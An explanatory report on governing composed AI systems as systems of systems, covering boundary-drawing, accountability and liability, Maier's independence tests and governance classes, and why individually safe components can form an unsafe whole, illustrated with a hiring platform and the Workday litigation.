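# Governing composed AI systems as systems of systems: boundaries and accountability

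## Composed AI systems and why their boundaries matter

A composed AI system combines several models, agents, tools or services to produce one result. A small example is a customer-service chatbot that looks up orders in one company's database and writes its replies with another company's language model. Each model, agent, tool or service is a component, and an interface is the point where data, instructions or permissions pass between components. When different organisations own the components and change them on their own schedules, the composed system begins to resemble what engineers call a system of systems, an assembly of independently run systems.

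Anyone who wants to govern such a deployment has to define its system boundary, which determines which components, data flows and people count as part of the system. Testing, documentation and human review apply to what is inside the boundary, so a mistake in drawing it affects all three.

### Models, systems, agents and orchestrators

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the distinction between "model" and "system" was inconsistent across them. The paper proposes working definitions for today's neural networks. A model is a set of trained parameters together with the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other parts. Under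 these definitions, a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before any user writes to it) is part of the system, not the model. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Act that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system.

The distinction has already mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the application's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components added at the system level had elicited the output.

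These definitions make it easier to tell where a system starts than where it stops. Sun and colleagues allow that an AI system may contain several models and that part of it may itself be an AI system. A video-analysis tool can therefore be both a complete AI system and a component of a larger one. The definition doesn't specify which of the two an organisation should examine.

The term "agent" is even less settled. The French data protection authority, in CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), notes that no universally accepted definition exists and that an OECD report from February 2026 lists around ten. This section uses the Commission's description, in which an agent takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for instance by calling another program. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide a task among themselves. Engineers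 also use the term "compound AI system", which AIhub's *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) defined as one that handles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. That is close to "composed AI system", but it describes the engineering and does not specify who owns the parts.

In many deployments, a developer connects the components with fixed rules that set which component handles a given input, what context it receives and how the results are combined. An orchestrator is a component that does the same work with more latitude. It divides a task, hands parts of it to other components and combines their outputs. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator is a language model that draws on a pool of agents, each listed with its capabilities, cost and tools. Given a request, the orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks, notes the dependencies between them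 and assigns each subtask to an agent. Independent subtasks run at the same time. The orchestrator then merges the results and either starts another round or returns a final answer. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), mainstream coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now support delegation from a main agent to sub-agents.

An orchestrator makes the system's boundary harder to define. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, point out that the same input can lead to different sequences of tool calls on different runs. A list of the components used in one run may therefore be wrong for the next.

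### A hiring platform with four owners

appliedAI Institute, which runs training on the AI Act under a programme funded by the Bavarian government, offers an example that is simple enough to follow and awkward enough to be useful. A large employer uses a hiring platform made up of several connected applications. A software vendor supplies the platform and a tool that screens CVs. A third party supplies a module that analyses video interviews, and the employer reaches it through the vendor's platform. The employer's own staff built an assistant, based on a language model, that drafts interview notes. Another vendor supplies a dashboard that summarises what candidates said about the process afterwards.

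| Component | Owner | Who can change it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Software vendor | The vendor | Data on each application, which the assistant uses |
| Video-interview module | Third party | The third party; the software vendor controls the connection | Data on each interview, through the vendor's platform, which the assistant uses |
| Interview-notes assistant | Employer | The employer | Draft notes for recruiters |
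| Feedback dashboard | Another vendor | That vendor; the software vendor controls the embedding | A summary of candidates' overall experience |

appliedAI Institute names the suppliers. The third column is an inference from that, since a company that hosts its own software can ordinarily update it without asking each customer. The real picture is likely to be messier. Vendors usually let customers adjust settings, so the employer may be able to alter how strictly the screener filters without being able to alter how it scores. And if the assistant runs on a model rented from an outside developer, a fifth organisation can change the behaviour of the one component the employer thinks of as its own.

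The platform as described has no orchestrator. The vendor's software carries data between the parts, and the assistant receives two streams of that data.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job after a long illness. The CV screener marks her down for an eighteen-month gap in employment, but not by enough to exclude her. She is still recovering when she records her interview, and the video module gives her a fairly low score for slow speech, again above the cut-off. The assistant uses both results to draft a note describing a candidate with dated experience and little energy. A recruiter reads the note and rejects her. Her illness has counted against her twice, although neither score alone would have been enough to reject her.

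The applicant is invented, but a real lawsuit raises the same concern. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case over a large vendor's hiring software, one plaintiff alleges that such tools can detect medical leave, or patterns that fit treatment and recovery, and screen people out on that basis. The plaintiff has yet to prove this claim, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the judge let it proceed in June 2026.

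If we now draw the boundary around the whole platform and apply the strictest requirements to everything inside, the dashboard's supplier has to document and test its product as though it selected people for jobs, even though it only summarises feedback and had no part in this rejection. appliedAI Institute warns that an organisation that draws the boundary too broadly may also take on a provider's duties for tools that it only deploys. (In the AI Act, a provider is roughly an organisation that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its own authority.) The employer might then guarantee the inner workings of a screener that it cannot inspect, while the vendor, which can inspect them, does less.

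If the boundary is instead drawn tightly around each component, no test reveals a problem. The vendor tests the screener on CVs and finds only a small penalty for gaps. The third party tests the video module and finds only a small penalty for slow speech. The employer regards its assistant as a writing aid, so it checks that the notes read well and match their sources. The double penalty appears only in the note, which combines the two results, and no one has tested the note against the applicants it describes.

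For this rejection, a sensible boundary includes the screener, the video module, the assistant and the recruiter, but not the dashboard. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the draft would apply a related idea in law, treating AI systems as one where their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The dashboard would belong inside the boundary if the employer began adjusting the screener in response to its reports, because it would then help shape rejections.

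### Where the system ends and who answers for it

Which components produced the rejection and who has to answer to the applicant are separate questions. The appliedAI Institute treats the first as a question about the system boundary and the second as one about what it calls the responsibility boundary. Hydari and Muzaffar make a similar distinction in business strategy. They separate the interface boundary, where users start tasks and software routes them, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off sit. They argue that an orchestrator can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary. Their case rests on theory and worked illustrations, not data, but it fits the hiring platform well. If the employer put a general-purpose agent in front of all four tools, recruiters would stop opening the vendor's screens, but the employer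 would still have to explain the rejection.

The Workday litigation has raised both questions. Workday acquired HiredScore in 2024, after the suit began, and argued that applicants screened by HiredScore's tools did not belong in the case. According to HR Dive, it called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform". The judge, Rita Lin, kept those applicants in the case for the time being, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025). Her ruling concerned the extent of the system and left open whether Workday was liable for what the system did. In June 2026 Lin addressed part of the second question. Maatman and colleagues report that she held a vendor directly liable, under California's employment discrimination statute, for its own part in regulated activity that it carries out for an employer, whether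 or not the employer is also liable.

Workday contests both points. In November 2026 filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that the features learned from different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions. The claim about separate products concerns the system's boundary and the claim about customers' decisions concerns accountability, so Workday could win on either one and lose on the other.

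"Who answers" can refer to causal responsibility, accountability or liability, which people conflate in ordinary speech. Causal responsibility concerns which components and people in fact contributed to the result. In the invented applicant's case, the screener's penalty, the video score, the note that merged them and the recruiter who relied on it all contributed. Hydari and Muzaffar follow the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. The EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, which *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) adopts, defines accountability more loosely, as being responsible for one's actions and able to explain them. Bovens's definition is more demanding because someone else must have the power to reject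 the explanation. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The three can fall on different parties. The third party's module may have helped to cause the rejection, the employer may have to justify it to the applicant or a regulator, and a court may order the software vendor to pay.

Technical definitions do not allocate responsibility. Sun and colleagues note that the OECD, whose definition of an AI system shaped the EU's, says it deliberately left liability and responsibility out of that definition.

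Governance, which sets goals and rules, should also be distinguished from management, which carries them out. Some definitions, such as the one *What Does AI Success Look Like?* quotes from the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, count managing as part of governing. The distinction matters in a composed system because different organisations may do each. For example, the employer's board can adopt a rule that no one loses a job because of illness, but the vendor's engineers, who do not report to the board, have to implement it in the screener.

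### What a governable boundary needs

A boundary is governable only if someone can describe it, someone has authority inside it, the things that cross it are visible, and someone notices when it changes, so drawing it on a diagram is not enough.

Describing the boundary means naming the components, their owners and the connections between them, and knowing what the whole system can do. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) contrasts the effects that a system can produce, which its construction determines, with the effects that rules, checks and monitoring cover. If the system can produce effects outside that coverage, it has capabilities that nobody governs. For example, if the employer's policies on automated screening mention only the CV tool, the assistant's use of video results is ungoverned. Rules can also cover effects that the system cannot produce. A rule against rejecting people based on the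 dashboard's findings would govern nothing if the dashboard only reports on candidates as a group. Capgemini, a consultancy, argues that no single organisation can fully define a system of this kind, because inputs originate elsewhere and feedback loops cross ownership lines. That overstates the difficulty for a platform whose parts fit in a four-row table, but it becomes more plausible when an orchestrator picks components as it runs.

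Authority means that some person or organisation can order a change inside the boundary, or stop the system, and expect the order to be carried out. The employer can rewrite its assistant at short notice. It can also stop using the video module, but to change how the module treats slow speech, it has to ask the software vendor to ask the third party. If a boundary encloses components over which nobody inside has this power, it overstates their authority.

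Visibility concerns what passes between components. To reconstruct the rejection, a reviewer would need the two results as the assistant received them, the note as the assistant wrote it and whatever the recruiter changed. Delegation between agents makes this harder. In the arrangement *MS-Eval* describes, each sub-agent works in its own isolated context and returns its results, so a record of only the main agent's exchanges would miss the steps the sub-agents took. Hydari and Muzaffar conclude that evidence about an output has to include the path that led to it, including the tools called and the choices made.

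Changes are the easiest thing to miss, because they may not look like changes to the system. A recruiter's edit to the assistant's instructions changes the system, as does an update to the screener. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for what builds up when an organisation's decision rules move out of its formal systems and into prompts, where they have no owner, version history or test record, and no one watches for drift. A sentence that tells the assistant to flag gaps of more than a year is a hiring policy, whether or not anyone approved it. Suppliers also add whole products, as Workday did by acquiring HiredScore. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reports that Judge Lin was unwilling to treat the newer features as outside the case merely because Workday had expanded or altered its tools over time. A customer that had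 drawn its boundary before the acquisition and never revisited it would have had no record of which applicants the new tools had scored.

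## Systems of systems: the engineering concept and who has authority over the whole

A supplier such as Workday can add to a composed system without asking its customers, because it runs its products for its own purposes. Engineers who built air defences, communication networks and traffic systems faced the same problem decades before anyone deployed an AI agent. They called their assemblies systems of systems, though they disagreed about which ones qualified. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposed the definition that most later writing starts from.

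### Maier's two tests

Maier's tests apply to an assembly whose components are themselves systems. The components have operational independence if they could still do useful work if the assembly were taken apart. They have managerial independence if they actually operate separately, with different managers acquiring, running and changing them at least partly for purposes other than those of the whole. An assembly that lacks either property is an ordinary system, which Maier calls monolithic, however complicated its parts are.

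An integrated air defence network has both properties. It links radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and command centres. Separate program offices buy these, and separate units, sometimes in different armed services, run them. A battery that loses its link to the network can still fire, and Maier notes that the fallback modes go down to a lone gunner with binoculars. A single missile has neither property. Its motor, body and sensor may be intricate, but none is much use alone and nobody operates one for another purpose. The type of equipment is not enough to make something a system of systems. If one body bought and ran the entire network, and removed whatever let the parts work alone, Maier would no longer count it as one.

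Shenhar and Eisner, who had tried to define systems of systems a few years earlier, put more weight on size and geographic spread than Maier does. Maier argues that the design problem changes when independent bodies develop and partly command the equipment, instead of one authority buying and commanding the whole network. In either case, the problem is much the same whether the equipment sits on one warship or across hundreds of square miles. Distance affects only the kinds of connection that are possible, since widely separated parts cannot share a power supply and their links are slower.

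Not everyone accepted this. Soyez, Morvan and colleagues (2026), who model fleets of automated port vehicles in *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems*, count both geographic distribution and a shared global goal among the defining features. They treat two vehicles that couple to carry a long container as no longer separate components until they uncouple. Their description of managerial independence is also weaker than Maier's. A component has it if it can work out for itself how to carry out a mission it is given. Nearly any AI agent would qualify on that reading. But someone else can still rewrite the instructions of an agent that plans its own subtask, or switch the agent off. Maier's version is more useful for governance because it depends on who can give a component orders.

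The managers can all work for the same company. According to O'Reilly's *20.2 Systems of systems classification*, an extract from Ian Sommerville's software engineering textbook, systems of systems include those that one organisation owns but different parts of it manage. For example, a bank whose lending and fraud divisions run their own models on their own budgets could build a system of systems without any outside suppliers.

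Maier observes that a system of systems always costs more than a monolithic system designed for the same purpose, because parts that can work alone duplicate one another's functions. People still end up with one by accident, because the separate uses are worth the extra money, or because no single customer pays the whole bill. The last reason fits rented AI, where a vendor spreads the cost of a CV screener over many employers and each pays only for its own subscription.

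Quality is also harder to guarantee without central control. In the 1990s, telephone companies could promise a certain quality of call because their network was centrally controlled. The Internet was not, so outsiders could launch voice calling over it without the cooperation of the people who developed its protocols. However, they could not promise clear calls, because those protocols did not limit delay and errors together. Similarly, a company that adds an AI tool to someone else's platform doesn't need permission to start, but it can't promise much about the result.

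### Three AI deployments

Suppose a software company runs an orchestrator that splits a programming job among fifty sub-agents. The company writes their instructions, sets their permissions and decides when each one starts and stops, so none of them has managerial independence. Most also lack operational independence, since a sub-agent created to test one file has nothing to do once the job ends. A few, such as a code reviewer, might be useful on their own, but Maier requires both kinds of independence. The sub-agents therefore form a single system, regardless of how many there are.

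The model underneath them is harder to classify. If the company rents it from a developer who hosts it and serves many other customers, the model has both kinds of independence. The orchestrator has its own managers, but it can do nothing useful without a model. Unless the company can switch to another developer's model, the arrangement falls between a single system and a system of systems. If the company downloads a model with published weights and runs its own copy, the developer cannot change that copy, and the whole is a single system again.

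*System-of-Systems Governance* (Morris, Place and Smith, 2006), from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, uses the term more broadly. It treats Mack Trucks' use of stability-control systems from Bendix, which also supplies rival truck makers, as a relatively contained system of systems. That classification is doubtful under Maier's tests, because a stability-control unit does little outside a truck and Bendix does not run it after the sale. A downloaded AI model is like the Bendix unit in that its developer does not run it after supplying it, whereas the developer of a hosted model runs it every time the company uses it.

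The hiring platform that appliedAI Institute describes is a clearer case, even though it has only four components. The CV screener can rank applications for an employer that doesn't want video interviews, and the vendor usually develops it for many such employers. The video module and the feedback dashboard could also work elsewhere, and their suppliers decide what goes into the next version. The interview-notes assistant is the least clearly independent because it draws on data from the screener and the video module. Its operational independence depends on whether it can still produce a useful note from a recruiter's own jottings. Even if it can't, the other three components are independent enough to make the platform a system of systems in Maier's sense.

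A traveller's personal agent might negotiate a late checkout with a hotel's booking agent. Each can do useful work without the other, and each takes instructions from a different party. It is debatable whether two such agents are a system at all. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, quotes the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839, which requires the constituent systems to provide a capability that none of them has alone. An agreement between two parties only just meets that requirement. The pair would not meet the definition that Soyez and colleagues use, because the traveller and the hotel want different prices and have no global goal in common.

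Fifty or a hundred sub-agents can form one system, while two agents can form a system of systems. A deployment can also move from one class to the other without any change to its code. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government in August, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that a company may believe it governs every agent involved in a service it built for human customers. If a customer then sends an AI agent to use the service, the system now includes an agent that the company does not govern.

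It is unclear how common this is. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and had not yet seen one deliberately connect different agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Most of the agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict limits. Consumers' own agents were only starting to use these services, so the organisations consulted did not yet routinely encounter the case of the two strangers.

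### Degrees of central authority

Deployments that qualify as systems of systems differ in who, if anyone, is in charge. Maier divides them into three types by the form of managerial control, though he grants that the evidence for this division is much weaker than for his two tests. In a directed system of systems, a central manager runs the whole for a specific purpose, and the components' normal operation is subordinate to that purpose, as in most air defence networks. In a collaborative one, the central body cannot compel anyone. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, writes standards that it can't enforce, although the large network providers can refuse to carry traffic that breaks them. A virtual system of systems has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. Maier's examples are the World Wide Web and national economies.

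Engineers later added an "acknowledged" type between directed and collaborative. SEBoK describes it as having recognised objectives, a designated manager and resources. The constituent systems keep their own owners, funding and goals, and change only by agreement. An international standard now includes all four types. According to SEBoK, most real cases combine several types, and the mix can shift over time. The Internet, for example, began as a directed system under a US defence research agency.

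Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, accepts the general scheme but objects to the names. "Directed" suggests an authority that he thinks no organisation has, since management always involves negotiation. Every system of systems needs collaboration, so "collaborative" doesn't distinguish one type from the others. And "virtual" has come to mean "implemented in software". He prefers to classify systems by governance and leave management aside. In his organisational class, governance and management lie within one organisation. In a federated system, the owners join a voluntary body that represents them all and agree to be bound by its decisions. A coalition has no formal governance, but its managers cooperate informally, for instance by giving notice before changing a data feed's format.

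Reid and colleagues' scheme is the only one of the three designed for AI agents. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with common rules, which either the participants agree among themselves or a mediating party sets. Open environments have no central authority, and any common rules come from standards that participants choose to adopt.

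| Scheme | Class | Who sets rules for the whole | Who can inspect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maier | Directed | The central manager | The central manager | The central manager |
| Maier, with the later addition | Acknowledged | A designated manager, by agreement with the owners | The manager, as far as the owners agree | The manager can end the joint effort; only owners can shut down their systems |
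| Maier | Collaborative | The main participants together | Each owner inspects its own system; others see what crosses the interfaces | Nobody alone; the main participants can refuse service |
| Maier | Virtual | Nobody | Each owner, for its own system | Nobody; each owner can withdraw |
| Sommerville | Organisational | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, through its system managers |
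| Sommerville | Federated | A voluntary body of all the owners | Whoever the body agrees on | The owners, if they carry out the body's decision |
| Sommerville | Coalition | Nobody; managers reach informal understandings | Each owner, for its own system | Nobody; each owner can withdraw |
| Reid and colleagues | Singular | The deploying organisation | The deploying organisation, within limits if a vendor runs the model | The deploying organisation |
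| Reid and colleagues | Federated | The participants, or a mediating party | Each organisation for its own agents; shared monitoring for what passes between them | Each organisation for its own agents; the shared framework can restrict interactions |
| Reid and colleagues | Open | Nobody; some participants adopt common standards | Each organisation, for its own agents | Nobody; each organisation can withdraw its agents |

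Maier and Sommerville say little about inspection or shutdown, so the powers in the last two columns are partly inferred from the authority described for each class.

The top rows of the three schemes look alike but cover different deployments. The software company with fifty sub-agents belongs in the singular tier, but for Maier and Sommerville it is not a system of systems, because nobody manages the sub-agents separately. The bank with two independent divisions is a system of systems, and Sommerville would call it organisational. Reid and colleagues would probably call it federated, because they count any unit with governing authority as an "organisation", including a division or a team. A bank that read "singular" and "organisational" as synonyms could overlook the need for its divisions to agree on common rules.

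The word "federated" is more confusing because it has two meanings. Sommerville reserves it for arrangements in which every owner is represented. Reid and colleagues also apply it to an online marketplace where one company dictates the terms and sellers' pricing agents compete under them. Those sellers have accepted common rules but have no seat on a body that writes them. When a deployment is said to be under federated governance, the meaning matters because participants who object to the rules can hope to change them only if they are represented, and otherwise can only leave.

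The hiring platform fits none of the schemes neatly. It has no body that represents the employer and all the suppliers, so it isn't federated in Sommerville's sense, and its contracts make it more formal than a coalition. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has a language model that repeatedly plans, acts and observes the outcome, so a CV screener may not qualify. If it did, the platform would fall in their federated tier, with the software vendor as the mediating party. Maier's types come closest, once the acknowledged type, a later addition, is included. The platform matches that type because recruitment is a recognised objective, the employer can appoint someone to manage the whole, and the suppliers change their products only as they choose or as their contracts require. But the employer directs its own assistant outright, so the platform also mixes types, as SEBoK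 expects.

Reid and colleagues handle mixtures better than the others in one respect, because they look at each link between agents. An organisation controls its internal links, a contract can cover a link between organisations, and a link to an unknown agent may be subject to neither control nor a contract. An employer could do the same for components that aren't agents and would find that its authority varies from one connection to the next.

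### When an organisation overestimates its control

Maier thinks many problems in developing systems of systems come from putting them in the wrong class. The developers believe they have more control than they do, so they fail to build in any other means of getting what they need. In a directed system, a designer can require a component to act against its own interest, at least to some extent, but in a collaborative system the component's owner is unlikely to agree. Maier's example is battle management systems that span several armed services. Command procedures that secure cooperation within one service may not do so across services.

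The International Space Station, which was still in development when Maier wrote, shows a different mismatch. National space agencies built its parts under their own authority, but most of the parts could do little without the others. The station needed a Russian component to stay in orbit, and NASA, which integrated the station, had limited influence over whether the Russian agency delivered it on time or at all. Its parts had managerial independence without operational independence. Maier sees two consistent solutions. A designer with real control can save money by building one tightly integrated system, while a designer without it should pay for enough redundancy that the station can operate with any one part missing.

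An AI product that depends on a single hosted model has the space station's problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the employer's interview-notes assistant runs on such a model, and the developer replaces the model, without announcing it, with a version that does better on most customers' tasks. Nothing the employer owns has changed, the connection still works and the notes arrive in the usual format. But the new version draws conclusions more readily. When it receives a low score for speech and a CV with a long gap, it writes that the candidate seems unmotivated, whereas the old version would have reported the two facts. The employer tested the assistant before launch and has no reason to test it again.

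The employer made its mistake before the update, when it treated the assistant as something it directed because its own staff had built it. Its relationship with the model's developer was collaborative at best. The developer has many customers and little reason to hold back an improvement that suits most of them just because it might harm one. If the employer had recognised this, it would have expected the model to change and kept some way of noticing when it did.

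Reid and colleagues say in a footnote that an organisation and the vendor that runs its model are jointly deploying one agent, so the arrangement can remain under singular governance. They add that singular governance means authority over the system and does not require the organisation to carry out every control itself. Counting one agent is sensible, since an assistant does not negotiate with the model behind it as it would with a second agent. Whether the organisation has authority over the system depends on the contract. If it can refuse an update or stay on a fixed version, it has roughly the authority that singular governance assumes. If it can do neither, the term overstates its authority.

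Morris and colleagues describe a real case of uncoordinated change from an earlier study at their institute. Developers were told to replace an old system that several others relied on. They knew they were replacing most of its interfaces, but nobody had told them to consider the systems that used those interfaces. Simply swapping in the new system would have stopped the whole system of systems from working. The staff who maintained the old system saw the danger and did the engineering needed to avoid it, although no rule required them to. People tend to notice a broken interface, but an updated model that keeps to the agreed format may produce worse notes for months unnoticed.

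Organisations can also underestimate their control. Morris and colleagues describe a company that dominated its local market, changed its business practices and required its suppliers to follow or lose its business. Separate firms owned the systems, yet the whole behaved like a single system under the dominant company. This counts against Sommerville's claim that no organisation ever has directing authority, and it makes ownership an imperfect guide to power in a composed AI system. A vendor that decides which third-party modules appear on its hiring platform may be able to dictate how they treat employment gaps, even though it owns none of them and its contracts don't cover this.

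### Designing without command

Maier offers designers who cannot give orders four principles adapted from the engineer Eberhardt Rechtin. He presents them as soft rules drawn from engineers' experience and supports them with a few well-known examples, so they carry less weight than tested findings.

One design principle is to seek stable intermediate forms. The idea comes from construction, where a building should be able to support itself at many stages before it is complete. Any participant may leave a system of systems, so whatever remains has to keep working, remain worth paying for and keep enough political support to continue. A designer should be able to remove a component without destroying the behaviour people want from the whole. The employer can probably do without the video module, since recruiters held interviews before it existed. The notes assistant may be harder to give up,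 even if it is removable in theory, if the employer has cut the number of recruiters on the assumption that software writes the notes.

Maier calls the choice of what to control "policy triage", after the practice of treating only the patients who would die without help. Designers who try to control too much will fail because they lack the authority, while controlling too little will leave them without a system. The group that wrote the MPEG standards for digital video found a good balance by standardising how a player decompresses a video stream, so that different companies' products would work together, and leaving compression open so that the companies could keep competing. An employer might try to copy this by specifying what a screener's score must mean and leaving the scoring method to the vendor.

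The comparison with video is limited. A company can check whether its player reconstructs a picture correctly, but there is no comparable check on whether 62 is the right score for a particular applicant. Without a way to verify the output, leaving the method entirely to the supplier is a bigger concession than it was for video.

Maier's third principle is that designers have the most leverage at the interfaces, which also hold the greatest dangers. When the components are highly independent, he writes, the interfaces are the architecture and "there is nothing else to architect". The Internet's oversight bodies deal almost entirely with interface standards and leave the applications and physical connections to others. The principle is also good advice about where to look in composed AI systems, but focusing on interfaces promises less there than it did for networks. Maier saw that standards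 would increasingly have to define the meaning of messages as well as their transmission. A language model can return a well-formed note whose meaning has shifted, and the note would still comply with a standard that covers only the format.

The remaining principle is to design the system so that each participant gains more, by its own standards, from cooperating than from going its own way. Joining the Internet costs little and brings access to the whole network, so people follow its rules voluntarily. Designers can also make each participant's welfare depend partly on that of the others. The hiring platform has weak incentives of this kind, because a supplier whose video score contributes to a wrongful rejection may lose nothing if the employer never traces the rejection back to the supplier.

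In 2006, Morris and colleagues turned similar ideas into an account of governance, with six characteristics they consider necessary. Most of these rest on the observation that no person or organisation has total authority over a large system of systems, even when one appears to. A defence department can create a program with authority to integrate several systems, but the owners of those systems still put their own stakeholders first. Common policies therefore have to come from collaboration, and participants will follow them only if it suits them. The account is old by computing standards, and Morris and colleagues admit that they cannot solve every problem they raise, but several of their points apply to AI suppliers with little change.

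Morris and colleagues distinguish intensive accountability, which a manager owes to a limited group of stakeholders, from extensive accountability, which takes in many groups with competing interests. Program managers are rewarded for delivering their own system on time and within budget, which can discourage them from spending money on a problem that arises only when the systems work together. The product manager of the CV screener similarly answers to the vendor and its customers. Rejected applicants are outside that limited group, so they depend on someone who considers the wider one. Morris and colleagues suggest making failures of interoperation visible to all participants, so that self-interest discourages bad behaviour where nobody has the power to punish it.

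They also accept that components will change on separate schedules, and propose some minimum rules. An owner should tell other owners about changes to its system's interfaces and functionality, and coordinate the timing where a change forces others to adapt. Where coordination is impossible, it should keep several versions running. Owners should also insulate their own systems from changes elsewhere and alter interfaces as little as they can. Including functionality matters for AI because notice of interface changes alone may not be enough. Sommerville's example of good manners in a coalition is a manager who doesn't change a data format without notice, and the developer in the interview-notes example would have met that standard.

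Even good rules reach only people who know they are participants. Morris and colleagues point out that a system of systems can include components whose owners are unaware of it. Their example is the Global Positioning System, whose operators have no reason to negotiate with everyone who builds on it. The developer of a popular model is in a similar position. It knows the employer is a customer, but it may not know that its model now helps to reject job applicants, and it would struggle to consult every customer about every change.

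Some tasks have to be centralised, such as setting the conditions for joining, including the communication protocols, and maintaining a register of what each system can do. Morris and colleagues would keep this central core small and stable, and let closely linked groups of systems change their local arrangements quickly as long as they preserve the agreed interface to other systems. On the hiring platform, the software vendor is the natural candidate to maintain the core because it already controls the connections. But it is also a participant with products to sell, so it may not be the best judge of which connections the employer needs.

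### Is "system of systems" a useful term?

Maier calls "system of systems" an "infelicitous" term because it formally covers almost anything engineers build, and he suggests that "collaborative systems" might be better. Engineers define a system as a collection of components that together do something no component does alone, and the components are often systems themselves. A personal computer, for example, is formally a system of systems because its disk drive, processor and monitor are each systems by that definition.

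O'Reilly's reference list for Sommerville's textbook includes a 2009 piece by D. Hitchins titled "System of Systems—The Ultimate Tautology". The title is a fair criticism of the bare phrase, and some official definitions are open to the same criticism. Slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2016) quote its 2012 definition, which applies the term to any system of interest "whose system elements are themselves systems". A desktop computer would meet that definition. The slides also include a complaint that definitions were becoming both more complicated and looser.

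Maier's two tests exclude plenty of systems, so they are not tautological. A missile fails them, and so does an orchestrator if the same company runs it, its sub-agents and the underlying model. A more serious difficulty is that managerial independence is a matter of degree. Maier requires only that components serve their own purposes "at least in part", and nearly every supplier has purposes of its own. Whether a hosted model counts as independently managed may depend on a contract clause about updates, so two careful people could disagree about the same product. This is a problem for anyone writing the term into law, but less so for an employer that only needs to find out which changes it can refuse.

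Agua, Correia and Gonçalves (2026) argue in *Systems-of-Systems* that nobody can design a system of systems in the traditional sense, and that it is better to think of it as a construct, a concept people use to make sense of a shifting arrangement. Part of their case is that ten elements can have 45 links between them, and if each link is either on or off, there are 2⁴⁵ possible configurations, or about 35 trillion, so many that engineers could hardly trace cause and effect through them. But the same reasoning would rule out designing an ordinary computer chip, which has vastly more possible states. Engineers design chips successfully because good design rules most of those states out.

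Agua and colleagues make a better argument about authority. Each owner can refuse a change or leave, so the form of the whole depends on negotiation that no designer controls. They list "assumed centralized control" among the causes of failure, which is essentially Maier's warning, although they reach it by conceptual analysis and report no new cases. Their view that real systems of systems are partly designed and partly constructed is also close to that of Maier, who had already limited the designer of a highly independent system to its interfaces. They still disagree with him about the boundary. If the boundary of a system of systems is partly a matter of interpretation, an engineer cannot find it just by inspecting the components, and different people may have good reasons to draw it in different places.

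For composed AI systems, the concept is mainly useful for identifying where an organisation's control ends. On the hiring platform, the employer can rewrite its assistant's instructions at once, but it has to persuade a vendor to alter the screener and may learn of a change to the underlying model only from its effects. A diagram of the four components and the data that passes between them does not show these differences. To find them with Maier's tests, the employer asks who can change each component without permission and what would still work if that component were gone. It most needs a fallback for components that somebody else controls and the rest of the system cannot do without, and counting its agents would not identify them.

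## Why safe components can make an unsafe system

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Once an employer knows who controls each component of its hiring platform, it might ask every supplier for test results. But even if every component had passed its tests, the results would not have revealed the double penalty that the rejected applicant suffered for her illness.

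### What separate tests leave out

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that does not appear when someone examines the components separately. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which behaviour is emergent only if nobody can deduce or explain it from what the single components do. The applicant's double penalty is emergent only in the looser sense, because someone who had read both suppliers' results and knew that the assistant merged the scores could have predicted it. Reading the results side by side may be enough to catch a predictable failure, but finding an unpredictable one requires running the whole system.

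*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that safe components do not guarantee a safe whole. The proof uses two agents, a sender and a receiver. The sender passes a number to the receiver and stops. The receiver runs a dangerous program if one particular number arrives, and otherwise does nothing. Alone, the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a number, so each is safe on every input. Together they are unsafe exactly when the sender passes the number that triggers the receiver.

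No list of approved agents can separate the safe pairs from the unsafe ones. Sender 7 is safe with receiver 8, and sender 8 is safe with receiver 7, so all four belong on the list. But the list then also allows sender 7 with receiver 7, which is an unsafe pair. A more cautious list could leave out every receiver, but that would also ban many harmless pairs.

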